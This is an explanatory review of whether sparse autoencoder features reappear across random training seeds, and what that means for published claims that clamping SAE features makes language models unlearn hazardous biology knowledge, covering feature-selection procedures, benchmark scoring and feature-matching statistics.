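# Are sparse autoencoder features stable enough across random seeds to support claims of unlearning?

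## Sparse autoencoders, random seeds and unlearning

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to split the internal activity of a large language model into parts, called features, that a person can inspect. Researchers have tried using these features for unlearning. They look for the features that carry dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological weapons, and suppress them, hoping that the model loses that knowledge and keeps the rest. But SAE training starts from random numbers, and two SAEs that differ only in those numbers learn partly different features. A successful unlearning experiment with one SAE therefore doesn't show how much of the success depended on its random starting numbers.

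### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers, which each layer of the network updates in turn. The list at a given layer is the token's activation vector, h. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, h has 768 entries, and in larger models it has several thousand. Whatever the model has computed about a passage by that layer must be in these vectors in some form, because the later layers compute from them.

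*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that individual neurons (the single units of a network) often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. The simplest way to read a network, treating each neuron as one concept, therefore mostly fails. The paper's definition also requires that changing the neuron's value alters the model's behaviour on those concepts, so correlation alone is not enough. This makes neurons poor targets for unlearning. If one neuron served both virology and cricket scores, silencing it to remove knowledge of virology would also damage the model's handling of cricket scores.

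The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular, and a model can give each concept one of those. Each neuron then responds to many concepts. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own. Either way, the practical advice is to study directions in activation space rather than individual neurons.

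### The autoencoder

An SAE is a way of finding such directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer vector z, which has one entry per feature. Row i of the matrix W_enc is the encoder vector of feature i. Its dot product with h, plus a bias, measures how strongly the feature's pattern is present, and the function σ sets weak or negative results to zero. Feature i fires when z_i is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as ĥ, which is the sum of the decoder vectors of the firing features, each multiplied by its z_i, plus a constant. The decoder vector of feature i is column i of W_dec. An intervention on a feature involves both vectors, since the encoder vector determines when the intervention happens and the decoder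 vector determines what it does to the model.

An SAE's width is its number of features, and its dictionary is the whole collection of them. Its L0 is the average number of features that fire on a token. For example, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, work mainly with GPT-2 SAEs that have 16,384 features, more than twenty for every dimension of h. Of these, 64 (0.4%) may fire on any one token.

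Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · L_reg(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on features firing, weighted by α. Reducing one tends to increase the other, because an SAE of fixed width can usually rebuild h more accurately if it may use more features. Ideally the penalty would be the number of features that fire. But that number stays constant under small changes to the weights, so it can't guide gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. The original recipe instead penalises the sum of the activations, the L1 norm. An SAE could lower this penalty without becoming any sparser by shrinking every z_i and lengthening every decoder vector to match, so designers hold each decoder vector at length one.

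An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations from a small number of features. The loss does not measure whether those features match concepts a biologist would recognise. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out an extreme case in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs: an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and reveal nothing about the model.

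Most SAE variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE, the original design, sets negative values to zero and relies on the L1 penalty, which also pushes down the activations of features that ought to fire.
- A TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the k largest values for each token and zeroes the rest, so that the designer sets L0 directly and needs no penalty.
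- A BatchTopK SAE, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the same budget to a whole batch of tokens, so that a complicated token can use more features than a simple one.
- A JumpReLU SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced, learns a separate threshold for each feature, passes values above it unchanged, and penalises the count of firing features by way of an estimated gradient.
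- A Matryoshka SAE, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct h on its own, which pushes general concepts into the early features and leaves details to the later ones.

The Matryoshka scheme changes the loss, so it can be combined with the other designs. The original experiments used it with BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that is also used in much of the work on unlearning.

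### Unlearning

Unlearning means removing a language model's ability to use or reveal a particular body of knowledge while leaving its other abilities unchanged. Experimenters specify this with two collections of text, a forget set that covers the knowledge to remove and a retain set that represents what the model should keep. In the SAEBench test, the forget set is a corpus of biology texts from WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and the retain set is a sample of Wikipedia articles.

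There are two broad approaches to unlearning. One changes the model's weights, typically through further training that makes the model worse on the forget set and holds it steady on the retain set. This produces a new model that runs on its own. The other leaves the weights as they are and edits the activations while the model runs. SAE unlearning, in the form that SAEBench tests, takes the second approach. The experimenter picks features that fire often on the forget set and rarely on the retain set, and forces them to negative values whenever they fire. Removing the edit restores the original model, including the knowledge that was meant to be unlearned.

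On the second route, the SAE is a working part of the system that has supposedly unlearned something, which affects reproducibility. A laboratory can repeat the same edit by using the published SAE file, but if it trains its own SAE from the published recipe, it is testing a somewhat different tool.

### Where chance enters

The first random choice in such an experiment is the SAE's starting weights. Gao and colleagues start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder because this leaves fewer features that never fire. Karvonen and colleagues also start the two as transposes of each other. One random matrix therefore sets both the encoder and decoder starting weights for every feature.

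The second source of randomness is the order of the data. Karvonen and colleagues train each SAE on 500 million tokens. They hold 250,000 activations in a buffer, draw random batches of 2,048 from it, and refill it when it is half empty. Training takes about 244,000 updates, each of which depends on the ones before. Chance can also determine which data the SAE sees. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues train some SAEs on a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations that pass through the buffer.

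After the SAE is trained, the choice of which features to suppress depends on a sample of text. SAEBench uses 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens from each of the two sets, or a little over a million tokens per set. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand will fire about a thousand times in such a sample, but those firings may be concentrated in a few documents that another sample may not contain.

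The last step is to test the edited model with multiple-choice questions on the subject it was meant to unlearn and on unrelated subjects. A model's answer can change when the order of the options changes, so SAEBench keeps only questions that the unedited model answers correctly in every order (24 orders for a four-option question). Lucky guesses rarely pass this filter, but the results can still depend on which questions were in the original pool.

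A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so that two runs with the same seed make the same ones. The literature does not always distinguish between two kinds of seed. A *training seed* fixes the choices made while the SAE is learning, chiefly its starting weights and sometimes the order of its data, so changing it produces a different SAE. An *evaluation seed* fixes the choices made when a finished SAE is scored, such as which texts are used to select features and which questions make up the test, so changing it measures the same SAE again.

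Retesting one SAE and training new ones with different seeds are easy to confuse because both are called reproducibility. Karvonen and colleagues require every SAEBench metric to be deterministic, so that a given SAE always gets the same score. This is sensible for a benchmark because it makes comparisons fair, but it has no bearing on what the next SAE from the same recipe would score. The compute required also favors retesting over retraining. By their timings, the unlearning test takes about ten minutes per SAE on a single consumer graphics card, after about half an hour of setup, whereas a new training seed requires another pass over 500 million tokens.

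"Another training seed" can mean different things. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave their SAEs the same data in the same order and varied only the starting weights, so the differences they found come from those weights. Barez and colleagues say that data order and randomness in the optimiser also influence the features. SAEs can also share a seed without outside researchers knowing. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed partly explains why an earlier report found matching features between neighbouring layers of those models.

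### Different solutions and reordered ones

Starting weights can still matter after hundreds of thousands of updates because the loss of an SAE is not convex. If it were, every downhill path would lead to the same lowest loss, and the starting weights would matter much less. Suppose a trained SAE has a feature for chemistry in slot 1 and a feature for French in slot 2, and a copy has the two swapped. Both have exactly the same loss. Averaging their weights puts a blend of chemistry and French in each slot, which makes the reconstruction worse. On a convex surface, the midpoint between two points can never be higher than both of them. The loss of an SAE instead has many separate valleys, and because gradient descent only moves downhill, different starting weights can lead it into different ones.

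The valleys in this example differ in nothing that matters. Paulo and Belrose describe the general case: shuffle the rows of the encoder, rearrange the columns of the decoder to match, and the "shuffled" SAE computes the same function with the same features, although its weights look quite different. This is permutation symmetry. Feature 4,012 in one SAE has no special relation to feature 4,012 in another, and any fair comparison has to pair up the features first. Ghosh and colleagues build the pairing into their measure of distance between two decoders D and D′, with every column scaled to length one:

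d(D, D′) = min over P of ‖D − D′P‖

Here P runs over all reorderings of the columns, so the distance is zero exactly when the two dictionaries contain the same directions in some order. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* that SAE research should prioritize consistency, also disregard the length of each vector, which is a matter of convention. Matryoshka SAEs are a partial exception to the symmetry, because moving a feature from an inner dictionary to an outer one changes the loss but not the full reconstruction.

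Other valleys contain different features. Suppose a model represents colours and shapes separately. One SAE might learn a feature for red and a feature for triangles, while another learns a single feature for red triangles, which is sparser whenever the two occur together. Reordering the features cannot turn one dictionary into the other, and both may reconstruct the activations fairly well. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to local optima of this kind, meaning valleys that training cannot leave by going downhill, though they acknowledge that one might have expected the optima to share more features.

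An unlearning experiment selects a few features, often ten or twenty, from a dictionary of thousands, and it matters a good deal whether a retrained sparse autoencoder (SAE) would contain the same ones. Song and colleagues list unlearning among the applications that assume the targeted features are well-defined and consistent. If they are not, an experimenter who varies the selection texts and test questions, however thoroughly, has still measured only one SAE. Retraining with new starting weights and a new data order would measure the remaining uncertainty, but it would take much more compute. Which of the starting weights, data order, selection texts and test questions must change between repetitions before an unlearning result is credible?

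## What a claim of unlearning with a sparse autoencoder asserts

"SAE unlearning works" could mean that one edit, made with one trained SAE, removed some knowledge from one model. It could also mean that anyone who follows the same method can expect the same result, even with a newly trained SAE. Researchers have mostly run experiments that bear on the narrow claim but worded their conclusions more like the broad one, beginning with the work that started this line of research.

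### The original procedure

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, studied two small instruction-tuned models from Google, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it. For gemma-2b-it, they trained their own SAE at layer 9 of 18 on 120 million tokens of web text, with an L0 of 20. For gemma-2-2b-it, they used a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3. Both SAEs had about 16,000 features. DeepMind had trained the Gemma Scope SAE on the base version of the model, but replacing the real activations with its reconstructions raised the prediction loss of both versions by nearly the same amount (0.86 and 0.89).

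Their main procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the forget set (text related to bioweapons) and the retain set (Wikipedia articles), and record how often each feature fires on each.
2. Discard every feature that fires on more than a chosen fraction of the retain tokens, such as 0.01.
3. Rank the remaining features by how often they fire on the forget set, and keep the top N.
4. While the model answers questions, set each of these features to a fixed negative value, −c, wherever it fires, and leave it alone elsewhere.

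The last step does more than delete something. If feature i fires with strength z_i and has decoder vector d_i, clamping it changes the reconstruction by

Δĥ = −(c + z_i) d_i

With c = 0, this only subtracts the feature's own contribution, which is called zero-ablation. With c = 20 or c = 100, it pushes the activation far below zero, a value the feature never takes by itself because SAE features are never negative. Farrell and colleagues also tried multiplying the activation by a negative constant, which produced about as much unlearning but more side effects, especially with several features at once.

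To measure what the model had lost, they used WMDP-bio, the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 four-option questions. The unedited gemma-2b-it answers 560 of them correctly (44%), where guessing would give about 25%. It answers only 172 correctly under all 24 orders of the options, the filter that SAEBench later adopted. The published count for gemma-2-2b-it, 1,522 out of 1,273, is a misprint. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, applied the same filter to the same model and counted 522, so the published figure probably has an extra digit.

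A model may pass the filter on some questions without knowing the answers. When Farrell and colleagues showed gemma-2b-it only the options, without the question, it still picked the correct one in all 24 orders for 39 of the 172 questions. The longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-bio questions, and the model tends to choose "All of the above" even when that option comes first. Some of the drop in accuracy after an edit may therefore come from losing a test-taking habit rather than knowledge of biology.

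To measure side effects, they tested accuracy on questions about US history, geography, computer science and human aging from MMLU, a general multiple-choice benchmark. The same filter left 97 of these questions for gemma-2b-it and 300 for gemma-2-2b-it. They also measured how much prediction loss rose over 50,000 tokens of web text.

### One feature, then many

Farrell and colleagues had their clearest success with feature 9163 of the layer-9 SAE, which fires on text about evolution, mutation and adaptation. Its peak activation was 10.88 in a sample of bioweapons-related text and 2.6 in a web sample of the same size. They clamped the feature while gemma-2b-it answered a question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats. In that question, the feature fires mostly on the correct option.

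After zero-ablation of the feature, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99, and clamping the feature to −5 hardly changed that. Between −10 and −15, the probability began to shift to one of the wrong options, and by about −20 that option had a probability above 0.99. Performance on MMLU didn't drop at any value down to −30. The edit worked for 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer options, and for other features and questions that number ranged from 2 to 24.

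The failure of zero-ablation makes it hard to say that the feature holds the knowledge, because if it did, deleting it should have been enough. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point about their own benchmark: steering a few key features can change a model's behavior even if the concept is spread over many, whereas zeroing features removes a concept completely only if the experimenter has found all of them. The confident wrong answer is also hard to explain as a simple loss of information, since a model that had lost the information and always chose the same letter would be right in 6 of the 24 answer orders. Farrell and colleagues leave open whether the edit destroys knowledge or replaces it with something false.

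They did check that the choice of feature matters. When they clamped random features that fire on the same question, some had no effect and others changed the answer but did a lot of damage elsewhere. Only clamping the biology features caused unlearning without much damage. This is good evidence that feature 9163 was special among the features of its own SAE, but it doesn't show whether a retrained SAE would have a feature like it.

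The results were worse with many features. On gemma-2-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues clamped the top 10, 20 or 50 features and compared the outcome with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method released with WMDP. RMU changes the weights in three layers so that activations on forget texts are misdirected and rescaled while those on retain texts stay the same. For a similar amount of unlearning, the SAE edit lowered MMLU accuracy more than RMU did, though it raised the loss on web text less. RMU also had an odd effect on gemma-2b-it, which afterwards chose option A for 62% of questions, up from 25%. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAE training or the intervention would have to change a great deal before SAE unlearning could compete.

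That conclusion rests on one SAE per model, and the two SAEs differ in almost everything. The method for selecting features was also different for gemma-2b-it. It involved estimating how much each feature contributed to the correct answer, clamping the top 20 one at a time, and dropping any that lowered MMLU accuracy too much. So when the results differed between the models, as they did in a control that used random decoder vectors, the cause could have been the model, the layer, the training data, the selection method or the seed.

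### How SAEBench turns a sweep into a score

The procedure leaves three settings open: the retain threshold r, the number of features N and the clamp strength c. SAEBench needs a single number per SAE, so Karvonen and colleagues run every combination of

- r = 0.001 or 0.01,
- N = 10 or 20,
- c = 25, 50, 100 or 200,

which makes 16 edited versions of the model. They discard those that damage the MMLU answers too much and take the lowest biology accuracy among the rest:

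a* = min { A_bio(r, N, c) : A_MMLU(r, N, c) > 0.99 }

Both accuracies count only questions that pass the all-orders filter, so both start at 1. Higher published scores mean more unlearning, and SAEs that remove almost nothing score near zero, so the score is evidently 1 − a*. A score of 0.3 would mean the best permitted version got 30% of the biology questions wrong.

This claim is about the best of 16 attempts, chosen and scored on the same questions. That is a reasonable way to compare SAEs that all get the same treatment, but it is less suitable for estimating how much a user would remove with settings chosen in advance. The MMLU condition is also strict. With the 300 questions that Farrell and colleagues had for gemma-2-2b-it, three wrong answers would rule a setting out.

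Unlearning results depend heavily on the layer. Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the latest layer that Karvonen and colleagues tested in that model, score near zero at every width, and earlier layers do best. A claim that the method works therefore applies only to certain layers.

### Later methods

Since 2024, researchers have mostly tried to reduce the side effects. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, suspected that the original edit intervenes too often. Their first variant, Clamp Prime, clamps a feature only when its activation exceeds a threshold slightly above zero. Their second, Refusal Clamp, uses the selected biology features only as detectors. When one fires strongly enough, the edit clamps a different feature, whose automatic label on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE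 features, links it to refusing requests.

They score each method by the product

Alignment = R_good × (1 − R_bad)

where R is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that survives the edit, on MMLU for R_good and on WMDP-bio for R_bad. Refusal Clamp reached 0.823, RMU 0.807 and Clamp Prime 0.796. Refusal Clamp cut WMDP-bio accuracy from 58.6% to 27.2%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 57.1% to 53.5%, while RMU cost nothing on MMLU. The lead over RMU is 0.016, for the best settings of each method and with a single SAE. Khoriaty and colleagues add that their comparison slightly favours their own method on subjects close to biology, because they selected features against harmless biology texts and trained RMU against Wikipedia.

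Dynamic SAE Guardrails, the method of Muhamed and colleagues, uses the whole passage to determine whether to intervene. They rank features by the ratio of their mean squared activation on the forget set to that on the retain set, keep the top 5%, and from these take the 20 that are most active on the forget set. For a passage x, they compute ρ(x), the fraction of its tokens on which at least one of the 20 features fires. The method clamps all 20 features on every token only if ρ(x) is higher than it is for 95% of the retain texts.

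The new method did much better than the procedure of Farrell and colleagues. It reduced accuracy on the 522 filtered biology questions to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for the original procedure, and all three kept about 99% of the MMLU answers. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the new method reached 26.7%, and the original procedure (52.7%) did much better than RMU (88.0%), so the ranking that Farrell and colleagues had reported does not hold across subjects. Muhamed and colleagues never retrained the SAE. The five runs they mention are repeated GPT-4 gradings of each edited model's answers for conversational quality.

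The most recent of these methods, from *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026), changes the SAE itself and addresses a narrower task. They fine-tune small language models on facts about fictitious authors from the TOFU dataset, then try to make the models forget some of those authors. They argue that ordinary SAE training does little to encourage a feature for one author, because the reconstruction loss rewards features in proportion to how much of the activations' variance they explain. In one model, the three largest directions of variation in the background texts had about 329 times the variance of the three largest that remained in the forget texts after they removed the background directions. Their SAE, SCALPEL, therefore adds a loss term that rewards features for responding similarly to different texts about the same author and differently to retain texts.

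Each method's settings were those that maximised a margin, which is the probability of correct answers about authors the model should remember minus the probability of correct answers about authors it should forget. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, SCALPEL reached a margin of 0.526 and a standard SAE reached 0.073. On Gemma-2-2B, the margins were 0.517 and 0.313, respectively.

Zehavi and colleagues then repeated the experiment with what they call five independent end-to-end seeds. Their appendix specifies that these seeds apply to the fine-tuning of the language model, and that the SAE seed was 0 every time. Each run trained a new SAE on the activations of a newly fine-tuned model and on a new sample of retain texts, but all five SAEs presumably started from the same weights. The error bars therefore include variation from the model and the data, but not from the SAE's initial weights.

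| Work | Language model | SAEs behind the main results | Training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues | gemma-2b-it | one of their own, layer 9 | 1 |
| Farrell and colleagues | gemma-2-2b-it | one from Gemma Scope, layer 3, L0 about 59 | 1 |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | gemma-2-2b | one from Gemma Scope, layer 7 | 1 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | gemma-2-2b-it | one from Gemma Scope, layer 3, L0 142; another with L0 59 for a test without forget data | 1 |
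| Zehavi and colleagues | three small models | five of their own per model and SAE type | 1 |

Every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind, so the three Gemma Scope rows do not represent three seeds. An edit that works at both layer 3 and layer 7, or at an L0 of both 59 and 142, is robust to that change of layer or sparsity, but this isn't replication across seeds. A lucky result at one layer may not recur at another, since the activations differ, but the shared seed makes it unwise to count the layers as independent draws. No two SAEs in the table differ only in their training seed.

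The SAEBench collection has roughly one SAE for each combination of settings, so it doesn't fill this gap. Karvonen and colleagues combined two language models, three widths, seven SAE types and six target values of L0, which makes 252 combinations for "over 200" SAEs.

### Four kinds of claim

Let Y(s, e) be the unlearning score of an SAE with training seed s in an evaluation with seed e. A typical experiment yields one value, Y(s₀, e₀). The other measurements needed depend on what the experimenter concludes from this value.

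A paper may conclude that *one particular SAE*, with a given list of features and clamp strength, removes the knowledge from a given model. This claim concerns Y(s₀, e) for new values of e, with s₀ fixed. Testing it requires new test questions but no other training seeds, because experimenters usually choose their settings using the same questions on which they report results. Muhamed and colleagues, for example, list values that combine into 48 settings for their own method and 150 for the original one. For each method, they report the setting with the lowest WMDP accuracy among those that kept 99% of the MMLU accuracy.

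Stability across seeds doesn't matter when the claim is about one model edited with one released SAE. The SAE is fixed, so anyone who downloads the layer-3 file from Gemma Scope next year will get the same features. Similarly, nobody requires a second Gemma, trained with another seed, before accepting that RMU changed the first. A company that offers a model through an API with an SAE edit attached needs evidence about that model with that edit, and retraining the SAE with other seeds would add nothing to that evidence.

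The objection fails when someone needs a new SAE. Khoriaty and colleagues point out that training and labelling SAEs is slow and expensive, which in practice restricts the method to models that already have them. Muhamed and colleagues list larger models and other model families as future work, and each of those models would need its own SAE. There is no reason to expect a seed that happened to suit Gemma 2 to suit another model.

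A conclusion about future SAEs concerns *the method in general*, and therefore the distribution of Y(s, e) over both seeds. Supporting it requires training several SAEs that differ only in their seed and repeating the whole procedure on each, including the selection of features. For a safety measure, the average may not be the most important result. Even if nine SAEs out of ten remove the knowledge, a developer who trains only one could get the one that leaves most of it in place.

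A single SAE can support the weaker general claim that SAE unlearning is possible, because one success proves it. This is arguably the most secure result in the work of Farrell and colleagues. Their conclusion that SAE unlearning has worse side effects than RMU is less secure. It is also a general claim, but it is based on only one SAE per model, one from Gemma Scope and one they trained themselves, and either seed could have produced an unusually poor SAE. Negative results need replication across seeds as much as positive ones do, although people tend to worry about seeds when a result is positive.

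To show that *one SAE type beats another*, an experimenter needs to train both types with several seeds, because the difference between two individual SAEs reflects both their types and their seeds. Karvonen and colleagues recommend a partial substitute, which is to train each type at several sparsities, with L0 between 20 and 200, and look for a consistent advantage, to avoid mistaking noise for progress. A lead at six sparsities is stronger evidence than a lead at one, but SAEs of the same type and width may share their starting weights across sparsities, in which case the seed could affect all of them in the same way.

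Rankings of SAE types can also depend on training details that have little to do with the type. In the first version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs had less feature absorption than the other types, meaning fewer cases where a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one fires in its place. After Karvonen and colleagues improved how they trained their ReLU SAEs, these had the most absorption of any type. They believe the earlier result came from a large number of features that never fired. This shows that a ranking based on one training run per type is fragile, but not that changing the seed can reverse it, because a new seed is a smaller change than a new training method.

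A ranking also needs more replication when the gap is small. SCALPEL's margin on Qwen was about seven times that of the standard SAE, so it would be surprising if changing the SAE seed alone reversed their order. A simpler contrastive SAE in the same experiment reached 0.528 to SCALPEL's 0.526, a difference too small to rank them. Comparing two interventions on the same SAE is easier. When Muhamed and colleagues switch their passage-level decision on and off for the same features, any luck that helps both versions equally cancels out. Other seeds are then needed only to check that the advantage isn't specific to that SAE.

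The most ambitious conclusion is that *this feature carries the knowledge*, meaning that the model stores its knowledge of evolution in this unit and not in some other. Suppose a retrained SAE had one feature for natural selection and another for drug resistance, and clamping those two worked equally well. Feature 9163 would then be one of several ways to interfere with the knowledge, and it would be a mistake to call it the place where the model stores it. The narrower statement "clamping feature 9163 to −20 changes the answer to the question about bats" would still be true, because the feature's decoder vector is a direction in the model's own activation space, and its effect on the model doesn't depend on which seed led to it.

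Supporting such a claim requires SAEs trained with other seeds. The experimenter looks for a counterpart of the feature in each SAE, then clamps the counterparts and checks whether the model loses the same answers. The claim fails if the retrained SAEs contain no counterpart. For feature 9163, the claim is already doubtful without retraining, because zero-ablating the feature had no effect.

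## How often a feature reappears under another seed

If a retrained SAE contained the same features in a different order, a new seed would hardly affect an unlearning experiment, because the selection step would pick the same features again. Researchers have tested this by training SAEs that differ only in their seed and counting how many features reappear. Published figures range from under 2% to over 90%. Some of that spread comes from real differences between SAEs, and some from differences in how papers define the same feature.

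### Matching two dictionaries

Most definitions start from cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For decoder vectors of length one, this is their dot product:

cos(d_i, d′_j) = d_i · d′_j

Here d_i is the decoder vector of feature i in SAE A, and d′_j is the decoder vector of feature j in SAE B. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular vectors. Both sets of vectors lie in the same language model's activation space, so they can be compared directly.

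Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature of autoencoder A with the most similar feature of autoencoder B, so several features of A may share a partner. Hungarian matching gives each feature of A a different partner, chosen to make the total similarity as large as possible. Both methods assign every feature of A a partner, however poor the fit, so researchers usually count a pair as a match only if its similarity is at least 0.7.

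Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They compute one Hungarian matching from the decoder vectors and another from the encoder vectors. A feature counts as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings and both similarities reach 0.7.

A small example shows how far these rules can diverge. Suppose two SAEs have three features each, with these decoder similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
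|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. All three similarities exceed 0.7, so 100% of A's features reappear in B. When matching from B to A, B2's nearest neighbour is A2, with a similarity of only 0.30, so only two of B's three features reappear in A.

Hungarian matching can use B1 only once. The highest total similarity is 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.75 = 2.00, which comes from pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. Two of these three pairs pass the threshold. If the encoder matching produces the same pairs, but with similarities of 0.85, 0.20 and 0.55, only A1 is shared under the strict rule. The same two SAEs therefore share 100%, 67% or 33% of their features, depending on the rule. Some papers skip the threshold and report an average similarity, which here would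 be 0.83 for nearest neighbours and 0.67 for Hungarian pairs.

In real SAEs, the choice between nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching makes little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched from nearest-neighbour to Hungarian matching, the set of matched features stayed almost the same (the intersection of the two sets was 97.8% of their union). Paulo and Belrose also found nearly the same share of common features with either method. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a study of image models, the ranking of SAE types stayed the same even when features were paired by how strongly they respond to 50,000 images instead of by their decoder vectors.

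The encoder requirement can matter much more. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) scored the same SAEs in several ways. For SAEs trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the strict rule. For ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, under 10% had such a decoder match and under 2% passed the strict rule.

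The strict rule is a better test for replicating an unlearning result, because two features with the same decoder vector but different encoder vectors would push the model's activations in the same direction on different texts. Even the strict rule doesn't guarantee that two features fire on the same tokens, since that also depends on their biases and, in a TopK SAE, on how strongly other features activate, because only the k largest activations are kept.

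### Two SAEs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose trained their main SAEs on 8 billion tokens, using the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M. These were TopK SAEs with 32,768 features. Two of them, trained with different seeds, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, the largest model in the study, the share was 30%.

The similarities fell into two clusters. The average similarity was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner, and 0.33 where they disagreed. Most features therefore had either a recognisable counterpart or nothing close to one, so the count depends less on the exact threshold than it would if the similarities were spread evenly.

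In the first version of their paper, from January 2025, Paulo and Belrose wrote that close to 60% of learned features could depend on the seed. This was the share of features in one SAE that had no counterpart in a second. Because a feature missing from one SAE may still appear in another, they trained seven more and compared all nine. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

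If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, about 1% of features (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight other SAEs. The actual figure is 35%, so the chance must vary a great deal between features, with some reappearing regularly and others hardly ever. The share found in only one SAE fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This suggests that some features would remain unmatched however many SAEs one trained, though nine SAEs are too few to establish where the curve levels off.

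Training choices also changed the overlap:

- Wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features.
- Raising k, so that more features fire on each token, reduced the overlap.
- Longer training increased it.
- On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs and Gated SAEs (which decide separately whether a feature fires and how strongly), both trained with an L1 penalty, agreed more than TopK SAEs did.

Features that fired often were more likely to have counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest were most likely to have none, although many unmatched features also fired frequently. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026, the later conference version of their position paper) reports a steadier trend in TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, with the average similarity of matched pairs rising from 0.51 for the rarest features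 to 0.96 for the most frequent. The usual unlearning procedure discards features that fire often on the retain set, so it probably removes many of the most reproducible features before it ranks the rest.

### Unmatched features can look meaningful

Many unmatched features are interpretable, so an experimenter might select them. Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B write a short explanation of each feature from 40 example texts, then use the explanation to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5. Features that more of the SAEs shared scored higher on average, but many that occurred in only one SAE also scored well.

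One feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the SAE trained with another seed had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words in foreign-language text. Paulo and Belrose picked such pairs because one feature had a good explanation and the other a bad one, so they aren't typical, but they show that a specific, easily described feature can be absent from an SAE trained with another seed.

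A convincing label is also weaker evidence that a feature represents a real concept than it seems. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at its random starting values remained competitive with ordinary SAEs on four standard evaluations. An unmatched feature with a convincing label may therefore represent a real concept that the other SAE missed, or it may be a largely arbitrary direction that fires in a describable pattern. An experimenter who chose features for unlearning by their labels couldn't tell which ones would reappear under a new seed.

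### Why earlier studies found more agreement

Paulo and Belrose cite two earlier papers for the finding that over 90% of features were common to SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds. One of them, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), reported that standard SAEs with different seeds learned similar features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference from their own results to the earlier work's use of ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries.

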